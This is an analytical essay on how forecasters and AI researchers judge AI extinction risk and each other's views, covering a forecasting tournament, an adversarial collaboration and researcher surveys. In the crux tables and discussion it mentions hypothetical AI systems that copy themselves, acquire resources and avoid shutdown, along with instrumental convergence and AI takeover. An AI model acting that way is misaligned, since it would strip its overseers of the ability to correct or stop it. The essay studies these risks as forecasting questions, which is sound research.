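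Projection could also explain why superforecasters did as well as experts at predicting experts. For example, if three experts put the risk at 0.5%, 3% and 15%, and each expects the experts' median to match their own forecast, they miss the real median of 3% by 2.5, 0 and 12 percentage points, or 4.8 on average. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% and assumes that experts agree with her misses by only 2.6 points. She predicts the median better than the experts do on average, even though she doesn't realize that they are more worried than she is.

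The tournament could have produced all of its main results about mutual understanding even if participants had only projected their own views onto others. People with low forecasts would have scored well, the most worried would have overestimated everyone else's worry, and superforecasters would have been better than experts at predicting superforecasters and no worse at predicting experts. Participants probably did know something about each other, since they could read other people's forecasts and reasons after the first stage. But a good score could reflect either that knowledge or merely a typical opinion.

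The gap ratio, which compares the perceived distance between the groups with the actual distance, would be a better measure of understanding. Lena and Omar predict no gap, while Ruth predicts one in the right direction but underestimates it in log-odds. Researchers could also compare participants whose own forecasts were the same. If two people both put the risk at 10% and one predicts the superforecasters' median much better, projection can't explain the difference.

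The problem also affects what the forecasts suggest about the real risk. Hadshar considers it plausible that people who predict others well are better forecasters in general, in which case their low estimates of AI risk would deserve extra weight. The evidence for this is limited. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the main experiment supporting reciprocal scoring did not have two groups predict each other. The argument is also partly circular if low forecasts earn high scores because most people gave low forecasts, since the majority view would then get extra weight just for being the majority view.

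### Why months of argument changed so little

Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of convergence would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who adjust their probabilities according to the strength of new evidence. It is less puzzling if participants mainly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no one could soon prove them wrong. They think this explanation fits the fact that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

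Both facts have other plausible explanations. A person who expects dangerous AI around 2050 should give a high forecast for 2100 and an ordinary one for 2024, however carefully they reason. The overestimates could come from projection, without anyone looking for confirming evidence. If the lack of feedback made worried experts stubborn, it should also have affected superforecasters, whose forecasts for 2100 couldn't be checked soon either. They hardly changed their minds, but a forecast near zero looks less extreme than an equally confident high one.

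Several participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed the format. One said they had never had a written comment thread in which both people learned and updated their beliefs, and had wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, but teammates' feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten most of their own reasoning. A third wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged tribal stubbornness.

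Some participants thought the other side had not understood the subject. One superforecaster who took AI risk seriously could not get skeptical superforecasters to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. A participant with the opposite view thought most of the worried camp had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with substantial criticisms of their position. The tournament could not settle these complaints, because participants predicted only each other's numbers, not the reasons behind them.

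In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger cited a smaller follow-up study in response to the criticism that participants had not engaged properly. People in that study spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and still converged very little. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that a somewhat longer discussion would have produced agreement. It is a weaker defense of the tournament's results on how well participants predicted each other's forecasts, since people might understand each other much better after that much discussion and still disagree.

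The experts who took part may also have been unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that joining such a tournament was a stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, they may have been more worried than other people in their fields. That would have skewed the experts' forecasts, and a superforecaster who accurately predicted what AI researchers in general believed could have scored badly.

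Answers about small probabilities can also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute surveyed the public separately, people's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower if the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than if it used percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. If wording can change people's own answers this much, it might also change their guesses about each other's answers. Errors in those guesses may then have little to do with what either person believes.

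The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the 2023 report the following summer, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, which The Unjournal had the AI model Claude 4.5 produce, the reviews questioned whether the dropouts had biased the results. They also raised the issue of anchoring, in which people's answers drift toward numbers they have just seen, because the organizers had shown participants earlier estimates of each risk. The reviews also criticized the report for lacking statistical inference and for using confidence intervals that did not properly capture the uncertainty. That criticism is especially relevant to any conclusion about five top-scoring AI experts.

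Anchoring could distort a test of how well participants understand each other's views. If everyone sees the same list of earlier estimates, people may move their own forecasts toward those numbers and expect others to do the same. Their predictions of each other's forecasts would then become more accurate, but only because they had all seen the same estimates.

The reviewers of the 2023 report received no written response from its authors. However, according to the 2025 paper, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, the organizers' decision not to keep everyone anonymous after the first stage "may have been a mistake". Its authors reason that someone who has taken a stand in public is more reluctant to abandon it. One participant had nearly the opposite complaint, that they never felt connected to their team, because it consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

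### What the first resolved questions showed

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-run questions were known, so the Forecasting Research Institute could score the forecasts. Several questions concerned AI progress, including four about benchmarks. Three used sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). The fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

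| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on these questions, but superforecasters did so by more, even though they were better at predicting other forecasters' answers. This is a good reason not to treat a high reciprocal score as a sign that someone is right about AI.

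Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On green technology, the experts were too optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts may simply have expected faster progress in their own fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-term risks.

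These results don't show how well either group understood the other. A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2% chance might have known that experts considered it more likely, and an expert who expected it might have wrongly assumed that superforecasters did too. Benchmark scores also don't settle the dispute over alignment difficulty. They show that AI became capable sooner than most participants expected, but a skeptic may have given a low forecast of risk because they thought capable systems would be easy to control.

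More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute has also announced a panel that will collect experts' predictions of AI progress over time. The announcement doesn't mention asking members to predict each other's answers. Unless the organizers add such questions, the panel will measure how much its members disagree but not how accurately they perceive that disagreement.

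## An adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller study of why people disagreed so much about AI risk. Eleven people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and eleven who thought it fairly likely discussed the subject for eight weeks, then wrote down the best arguments on both sides. Each group described the other's arguments fairly well, but their forecasts stayed far apart. The organizers concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement. This is plausible, but the organizers themselves judged how well the descriptions matched. Some of the worst matches also concerned how AI systems acquire their goals, the part of the dispute closest to alignment difficulty.

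### Where the method comes from

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration because he disliked the way scientists usually argue in print. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he says that critics often caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed. Their targets reply the same way, and hardly anyone concedes anything. He proposed that opponents run experiments or write papers together instead. When he did this with Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist he did not entirely trust, they chose an arbiter they both trusted. Their published protocol had the arbiter keep the records. It also required both sides to accept in advance that the first experiment would be inconclusive, and allowed each to propose another after seeing the results.

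Kahneman had learned from experience why people need that second chance. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, once disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He designed experiments and got her to agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The results came out as he had predicted, but within minutes she found a clever explanation of why they fitted her theory. When she designed a test of his view and her prediction came true, he did the same. Knowing a result makes it much easier to think of a way to reconcile it with a theory, an advantage Kahneman called the "15 IQ point benefit".

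Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on the 2022 tournament, also promotes the method. He and Cory Clark founded a project to help scholars who disagree work together, often after they have taken opposing positions in public (Clark and Ferguson, *Adversarial Collaborations*). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, sets out a version in which each side should first show that it can describe the other's views fairly. The two sides then agree on what evidence would move each toward the other. The first step resembles an ideological Turing test, though it does not require blind judges.

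Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. They found that scholars rarely gave up their original theory but often came to understand the problem better. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All 29 came from projects that had published their results or were about to, so the survey provides little evidence about collaborations that broke down.

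According to Wikipedia's *Adversarial collaboration*, Tetlock thinks the method is least feasible when it is most needed, because opponents then belong to hostile camps and have no agreed way to show that a view is false. He expects it to work best in a "murky middle", where conditions for testing theories are poor but not hopeless. The dispute over AI catastrophe is a hard case by this standard, since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon.

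### Who took part and what they did

The organizers chose skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, given good reasons and been easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, they looked for good communicators whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and ended up with a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Participants chosen for explaining themselves well and cooperating with opponents probably understand those opponents better than most researchers do.

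Before the discussions, the organizers asked the skeptics to read material on AI risk, including *Most Important Century*, a series by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with experts who took the risk seriously. The organizers assigned no comparable reading to the concerned group. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

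The two groups talked mainly on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long video call with someone from the other group. The organizers asked them to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls.

Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. As in the tournament, an AI that took permanent control but let most people live would not count.

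| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end of the collaboration, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried concerned participant. The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank by about 20% when measured in percentage points, but only about 8% in log-odds.

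Little of this change seems to have come from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to respond to AI risk, which was in the news after the release of GPT-4. A fourth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition of one. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and the sixth gave no reason.

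The strict definition does not explain the disagreement either. The organizers also asked about a disaster in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, which could leave billions of survivors. The median probability was 1% among the skeptics and 32% in the concerned group.

### How the concerned group described the skeptics

In a closing survey, the organizers asked everyone for each side's three best arguments, then grouped similar answers. The table pairs the skeptics' arguments for lower risk with the closest arguments that concerned participants attributed to them.

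| Skeptics' own arguments | The concerned group's version |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Several things, many of them unprecedented, would have to go wrong |
| Killing everyone is hard, and many people could survive | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people is not |
| Theoretical arguments should not count for much without real examples | The arguments are mostly theoretical and have little evidence behind them |
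| People will probably solve the problems of alignment and control | People may be able to stop dangerous AI, as they have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| There is too little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people | Not listed |
| 2100 is too soon, even if dangerous AI comes eventually | Not listed |

The first three arguments match closely, but the answers that Rosenberg and colleagues quote suggest the groups gave them different weight. They quote five skeptics who said that extinction would take many steps, but only two concerned participants who attributed this argument to the skeptics. For the argument that killing everyone would be difficult, they quote two skeptics and five concerned participants. These are examples rather than a full count, so the difference may mean little. If it is real, the concerned group knew the skeptics' arguments but misjudged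 which mattered most to them.

The last row understates what the concerned group knew. Elsewhere in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, one concerned participant called the delay in integrating AI into the economy the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point. Another wrote that turning AI into commercial products is much harder than building impressive demonstrations. Neither wrote exactly that 2100 is too soon, but both knew that skeptics expected AI's effects to come slowly. The organizers' summary has no entry for this argument.

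Omitting the skeptics' point about AI's goals may be more serious. One concerned participant did write that killing everyone would probably require an AI that actively wanted to. But some skeptics went further and gave reasons to expect AI to be friendly. One argued that AI systems would have good values because developers would train them on human data, with human goals and restrictions. Another wrote that for language models, training and alignment are "one and the same". These are the skeptics' most direct arguments that alignment may be easy, but no concerned participant quoted in the summary attributed them to the skeptics.

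The concerned group had probably come across the idea. During the project, one of its members argued that a system could copy human behavior across its training data without copying the mental processes behind it, and might then act very differently in a new situation. Concerned participants may have left out the skeptics' argument because they thought it was weak. The organizers had asked for the *best* arguments, so participants could reasonably pick the ones that seemed strongest rather than the ones skeptics cared about most.

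The wording also allowed participants to answer with a steelman. One concerned participant offered the skeptical argument that a superintelligent AI might be unable to seize power if many other AI systems were nearly as capable and had an interest in stopping it. This is a good argument, but the closest thing to it in the quoted skeptics' answers is one sentence saying that AI systems would want to prevent the development of deadly ones. Liv Boeree later arranged an "anti-debate" on AI policy in which she explicitly had Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball steelman each other. The organizers of the 2023 study could have discouraged steelmen by asking which arguments the other side relied on most.

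### How the skeptics described the concerned group

The skeptics' list was closer to the original, perhaps because they had done the reading and spent more time on the project.

| The concerned group's own arguments | Skeptics' version |
|---|---|
| Alignment is a hard problem that nobody knows how to solve | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
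| AI is progressing fast | AI has progressed very fast, often faster than people predicted |
| Past events are a poor guide to such a transformative technology | Past events are a poor guide to unprecedented situations |
| Short-term incentives may make developers careless | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Not listed |
| Not listed | Powerful technology that people poorly understand is inherently risky |

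One skeptic, given the pseudonym Blake by the organizers, wrote some answers in the voice of a concerned participant. In them, Blake complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and said they had given no convincing argument against worrying about instrumental convergence.

The skeptics' list is missing an argument that reverses one of their own. As a concerned participant called Teshi explained on the forum, skeptics list the things that must happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which gives a small chance of extinction. Many concerned people instead list the things that must happen for humanity to survive, so multiplying gives a small chance of survival. Suppose there are five such conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met if the earlier ones are. If all five are necessary for extinction, its probability is at most about 3%. If all five are necessary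 for survival, the probability of extinction is at least about 97%.

Someone who lists only the individual reasons for concern could therefore miss how a concerned person combines them. At least one skeptic, Blake, had heard the argument in a call, when a concerned participant said that very few of the ways things could go would leave humans alive. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who gave this argument in the survey, so perhaps few concerned participants considered it one of their three best arguments.

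The skeptics named alignment as a problem but said little about why it is hard. One wrote that ensuring safety will be hard, and another called alignment "unsolved/unsolvable". Members of the concerned group gave reasons. One pointed out that many very competent people had worked on the problem and made little progress, and another argued that only a narrow range of goals would lead an advanced system to preserve human civilization. "Unsolvable" also overstates the concerned group's view, since its median member gave a 5% chance that an agreed theoretical solution would exist as early as 2030. Still, these were survey answers, and the skeptics may have been able to explain more than they wrote.

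The skeptics also gave the argument, which the concerned group made much less often, that society should prepare for extremely dangerous scenarios even if they are unlikely. This is a good reason for someone who puts the risk at 0.1% to support work on AI safety. But someone who puts it at 25% does not need a special argument for preparing for unlikely events. The skeptics may have given a reason that would persuade people like themselves, which would be a subtle form of false consensus.

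### Whether misunderstanding caused the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues call their results moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or understood each other. They reason that after weeks of discussion, each side could state most of the other's arguments but still disagreed strongly.

This argument is stronger than the imperfect matches might suggest. If misunderstanding had been the main cause of the disagreement, even a partial improvement in understanding should have brought the forecasts noticeably closer together. A skeptic who can explain instrumental convergence, rapid progress and incentives to be careless, but still puts the risk at 0.12%, probably won't move to 20% on learning that concerned people also think survival requires many things to go right.

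Nobody measured whether understanding improved, because the organizers did not ask participants to summarize the other side's arguments before the project began. Many of the skeptics had already debated AI experts in the tournament and may have known most of the arguments by April. If so, the project did not test what happens when people who misunderstand each other come to understand each other. An earlier survey would have let the organizers check whether the participants whose summaries improved the most also changed their forecasts the most, although 22 people would be too few for a firm answer.

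The organizers also judged the match themselves. They sorted the free-text answers under short headings they had written, then compared the headings. Two people can both say that alignment is hard for different reasons, and a short heading hides the difference. No one tested whether readers could tell a skeptic's account of the concerned view from one written by a concerned expert, as researchers have done in the blind experiments on other topics. Rosenberg and colleagues also don't report whether the people described thought the descriptions were accurate. Participants summarized each other's views directly to each other in the calls, but there are no published figures on how often the other person accepted the summary. The organizers shared some results with participants, who suggested revisions to the account of where the groups disagreed. This may have caught some errors, but it is not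 the same as asking each skeptic whether they would endorse the concerned group's list.

This check would have taken little effort. The organizers could have mixed both versions of the skeptics' arguments, removed the names, and asked the skeptics which ones they would use themselves. They could then have done the same for the concerned group, giving two scores that did not depend on their own judgment.

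The organizers did ask participants what they thought of the other group in general:

| Group giving the rating | Satisfied or very satisfied | Dissatisfied or very dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, rating the concerned group | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Concerned, rating the skeptics | 6 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Rosenberg and colleagues treat these ratings as further evidence that neither group misunderstood the debate. That inference seems weak, because someone may be satisfied with a friendly, hardworking opponent who misunderstands their argument, or dissatisfied with one who understands it perfectly but won't change their mind. In their comments, some participants said that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or based its own on factual mistakes. So at least a few of those best placed to judge thought misunderstandings remained after eight weeks.

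Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether such a complaint is right. A skeptic called Gus wrote that an AI might not care about humans at all, and might be just as happy spending its time on pure mathematics. A concerned reader could see this as a failure to grasp instrumental convergence, since a system devoted to mathematics would have a use for every computer on Earth. But Gus also reported having followed the arguments for instrumental convergence, and thought people should be very skeptical of thought experiments like these. Gus seems to have understood the argument and rejected the kind of reasoning behind it.

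Rosenberg and colleagues think many of the disagreements were of this sort. Skeptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theory and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as an AI smarter than people. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. For skeptics, it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, and for concerned participants, it was the claim that humanity would carry on safely alongside something more intelligent than itself. The organizers write that the groups often talk past each other as a result.

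They also concede that there may be a kind of understanding "deeper than being able to summarize one another's arguments", which could take longer to achieve. For example, a skeptic may know that concerned people trust theoretical arguments but have no idea why a sensible person would. It isn't clear how to measure this deeper understanding. One option is to ask people to predict how an opponent would respond to an argument or piece of evidence that neither has seen before, so that they can't just repeat what the opponent has already said.

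### What would change each group's mind

The search for cruxes produced the material for such a test. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned the most promising into questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives group medians for four of the events. The starting forecasts of catastrophe were 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the skeptics.

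| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: forecast if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that a theoretical solution to alignment exists | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
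| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |

To compare the questions, the organizers calculated how much each person expected to learn from the answer, as a share of what they would learn from being told for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the concerned group expected to learn most from whether alignment researchers would become less worried (a median of 2.4%), and the skeptics from whether superforecasters would become more worried (1.2%). Both questions were about a change of mind among people the group already trusted. The groups' top five questions otherwise had nothing in common. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' included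 whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone and whether an AI would interfere in an election.

The question about a theoretical solution is the most relevant to alignment difficulty, and the two groups gave it the same median probability. Such a solution would almost remove the concerned group's worry but would make no difference to the median skeptic. This suggests that the skeptics' low forecasts did not come from an expectation that theorists would solve alignment soon. The skeptics may have expected ordinary engineering to be enough, thought that even a misaligned system could not kill everyone, or given little weight to the verdict of a panel the other side chose. A concerned researcher would therefore not reassure skeptics by pointing to progress in alignment theory, or alarm them by pointing to the lack of it.

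The best shared crux was the last event in the table. The organizers worded it around the work of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They illustrate its effect with Blake and a concerned participant called Yael:

1. Yael put the risk at 22.9% and Blake at 0.20%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart.
2. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, which would *widen* the gap to about 30.3 points.
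3. If they did not, Yael would go down to 19.4% and Blake would stay at about 0.20%, which would narrow it to 19.2 points.
4. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%. The organizers' method of averaging the odds combines these into 22.2%.
5. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point less than before.

Rosenberg and colleagues, who score disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain. Yael and Blake would converge only if evaluators did not find the abilities. Yael would then become less worried, and Blake's view would hardly change. Concerned participants disagreed among themselves about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that someone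 was testing well enough to detect the abilities.

The cruxes look weak partly for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it to 1%, because a larger chance would push the average above 0.1%. Skeptics could be quite open to changing their minds and still expect no single question to make much difference.

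Participants also found it hard to say what would change their own minds. One question was about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of it. The second figure was lower than their forecast before they considered the question. We can hardly expect an opponent to predict an answer that changes this much. Kahneman's experience with Treisman also suggests that people who say now that a result in 2030 would change their minds may explain it away once they see it.

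The organizers did not ask participants to guess the other group's answers to these questions. Doing so could have shown whether skeptics knew that an alignment solution would reassure the concerned group, and whether concerned participants knew that it would not sway skeptics. The closing survey tested only knowledge of arguments, and someone can know an opponent's arguments without knowing which ones the opponent's forecast depends on.

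### Agreement that the main forecast concealed

The groups agreed about much more than their other forecasts for 2100 suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically important fields. A concerned researcher who thinks these skeptics don't expect powerful AI would be wrong about nearly all of them.

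At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in human well-being, whether caused by misaligned AI or by people misusing AI. The table shows, for each period, the median probability of at least one of these outcomes.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
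|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics mostly expected any disaster to come later. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450 and three skeptics said never. Several skeptics objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. Gus considered a 1% risk high, and Blake put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because Blake was also concerned about the risk. The label "skeptical" could easily mislead someone who knew only the forecast of 0.12%.

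Forecasts about the year 3023 are speculative, and many participants stressed that they had little confidence even in their forecasts for 2100. The similar totals also do not show that the groups agree about alignment difficulty, because the outcomes included deliberate misuse of AI, and a skeptic might expect people to do terrible things with well-aligned systems.

Rosenberg and most of the same colleagues published this work in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. In the abstract, they emphasize the lack of change in long-term forecasts and the closer agreement over longer periods, and they call for research on whether the results hold for other experts and topics. No one seems to have repeated the survey of arguments with new participants. Researchers are still developing the method, though. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used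 AI to help with a dispute between psychologists. AI could also make it easier to repeat the 2023 study with hundreds of people, for example by sorting their written arguments, as long as the people described had the final say on whether the descriptions were right.

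## Surveys in which researchers guessed their colleagues' opinions

The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks talking to their opponents. Most AI researchers never do that, and they form their impressions of colleagues from papers, conferences and social media. A few surveys have asked researchers for their own views and what they expected others to think. Language researchers were about right, on average, about how many colleagues thought an AI catastrophe plausible, but they greatly overestimated how many believed that larger models would solve nearly everything. Alignment researchers misjudged one another on several questions about their own field. These surveys asked about a whole community rather than the side respondents disagreed with, so they are only indirect evidence of how well rivals understand each other.

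### The NLP Community Metasurvey

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. They reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They took the idea from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that the received wisdom in a field may reflect only "what most people think most people think".

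The survey had 480 respondents. The results cover the 327 who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who had done so. Respondents marked whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with each of 32 statements. They had no neutral option but could call a statement ill-posed or say they knew too little to answer. After each group of statements, they estimated what share of active NLP researchers would agree, by choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues then averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

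The table lists the four largest errors that bear on research and ethics, then all four statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and large-scale risk. The survey's instructions left the definition of AGI to each respondent.

| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
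| NLP researchers should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
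| Recent large models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

Respondents made their largest error on scaling, where they expected a nearly even split but about five in six rejected the statement. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect what most of the field believed. If something similar happens in the dispute over AI risk, a small but prominent group could look like half the field to its opponents.

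Some of the error may come from the sample. Respondents had to predict the opinions of everyone who publishes regularly in the field, but the "actual" figures come only from those who answered. About 73% of them worked in universities. 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association. If researchers in industry believed in scaling more than academics did and answered less often, the predictions were more accurate than they look. But this can't explain all the errors. Even among industry respondents, 68% wanted NLP to draw more on other fields, well above the predicted 53%.

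The percentages are dated, because the survey took place before ChatGPT was released. In the 2023 version of the paper, Michael and colleagues already noted that GPT-4 and further gains from scaling might have changed people's views.

### Why the accurate predictions are less impressive than they look

The average prediction was within two percentage points of actual agreement on the statement about catastrophe and on both statements that mentioned AGI. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community knows AGI is controversial. But people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, which is accurate when opinion is evenly divided. Across the 32 statements, average predictions ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%.

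Someone who knew nothing about the field and chose 40–60% every time would have missed by about 17 points on average. Respondents typically missed by more. When Michael and colleagues grouped them by confidence in their predictions, the average error ranged from 18.5 points among the "slightly confident" to 20.9 among the "completely confident". (The comparison with 17 points assumes that they measured these errors from the midpoint of each range, as they did elsewhere.) The average of everyone's predictions missed by only about 12 points, because some individual errors cancelled out.

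For example, respondents predicted on average that 35% of researchers would favor government regulation of NLP, and 41% did. But 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than 20% would.

An accurate average can hide false consensus. Suppose that the 36% who considered a catastrophe plausible thought half the field agreed with them, while the other 64% thought only 30% of the field considered it plausible. The average would be 0.36 × 50 + 0.64 × 30, or about 37%, the same as in the survey. Both groups would have overestimated their own support, but their errors would have cancelled out. Separating the predictions by each person's opinion would show whether this happened.

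Respondents could also guess the right percentage without knowing what their colleagues feared. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post by one of the organizers, mentions that respondents interpreted the statement about catastrophe in very different ways. Some had in mind a system that behaves badly in unfamiliar conditions and launches weapons, rather than an AI that pursues its own goals. A reader of the post pointed out that "plausible" could mean a chance of 1% or more, or just "not impossible". About 23% of respondents thought such a catastrophe plausible but still expected NLP research to have a positive effect on the world.

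Michael and colleagues also looked for opinions that varied together. The belief that catastrophe was plausible tended to go with doubts about the scientific value of NLP research and its future benefits, views that have little to do with MIRI's. Concern about AGI belonged mainly to a separate pattern, along with the belief that recent models were steps toward AGI. Each pattern accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Still, a skeptic who assumed that all researchers who worried about catastrophe were impressed by large language models would have been wrong about some of them.

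### What alignment researchers got wrong about one another

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, asked alignment researchers similar questions, and about 125 answered (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They first gave their own view ("I think X") and later their guess at their colleagues' view ("I think the alignment community as a whole believes X").

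They made several mistakes:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did.
- They expected the community to see alignment research as incompatible with capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. In fact most respondents rejected that view.
- More than 55% wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary, while they expected a lukewarm response from others.
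- They overestimated how much the community valued high intelligence, by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much it valued hard work and the ability to collaborate.

Berg and colleagues give charts for most of these results rather than a single measure of error, so the errors are hard to compare in size with those in the NLP survey.

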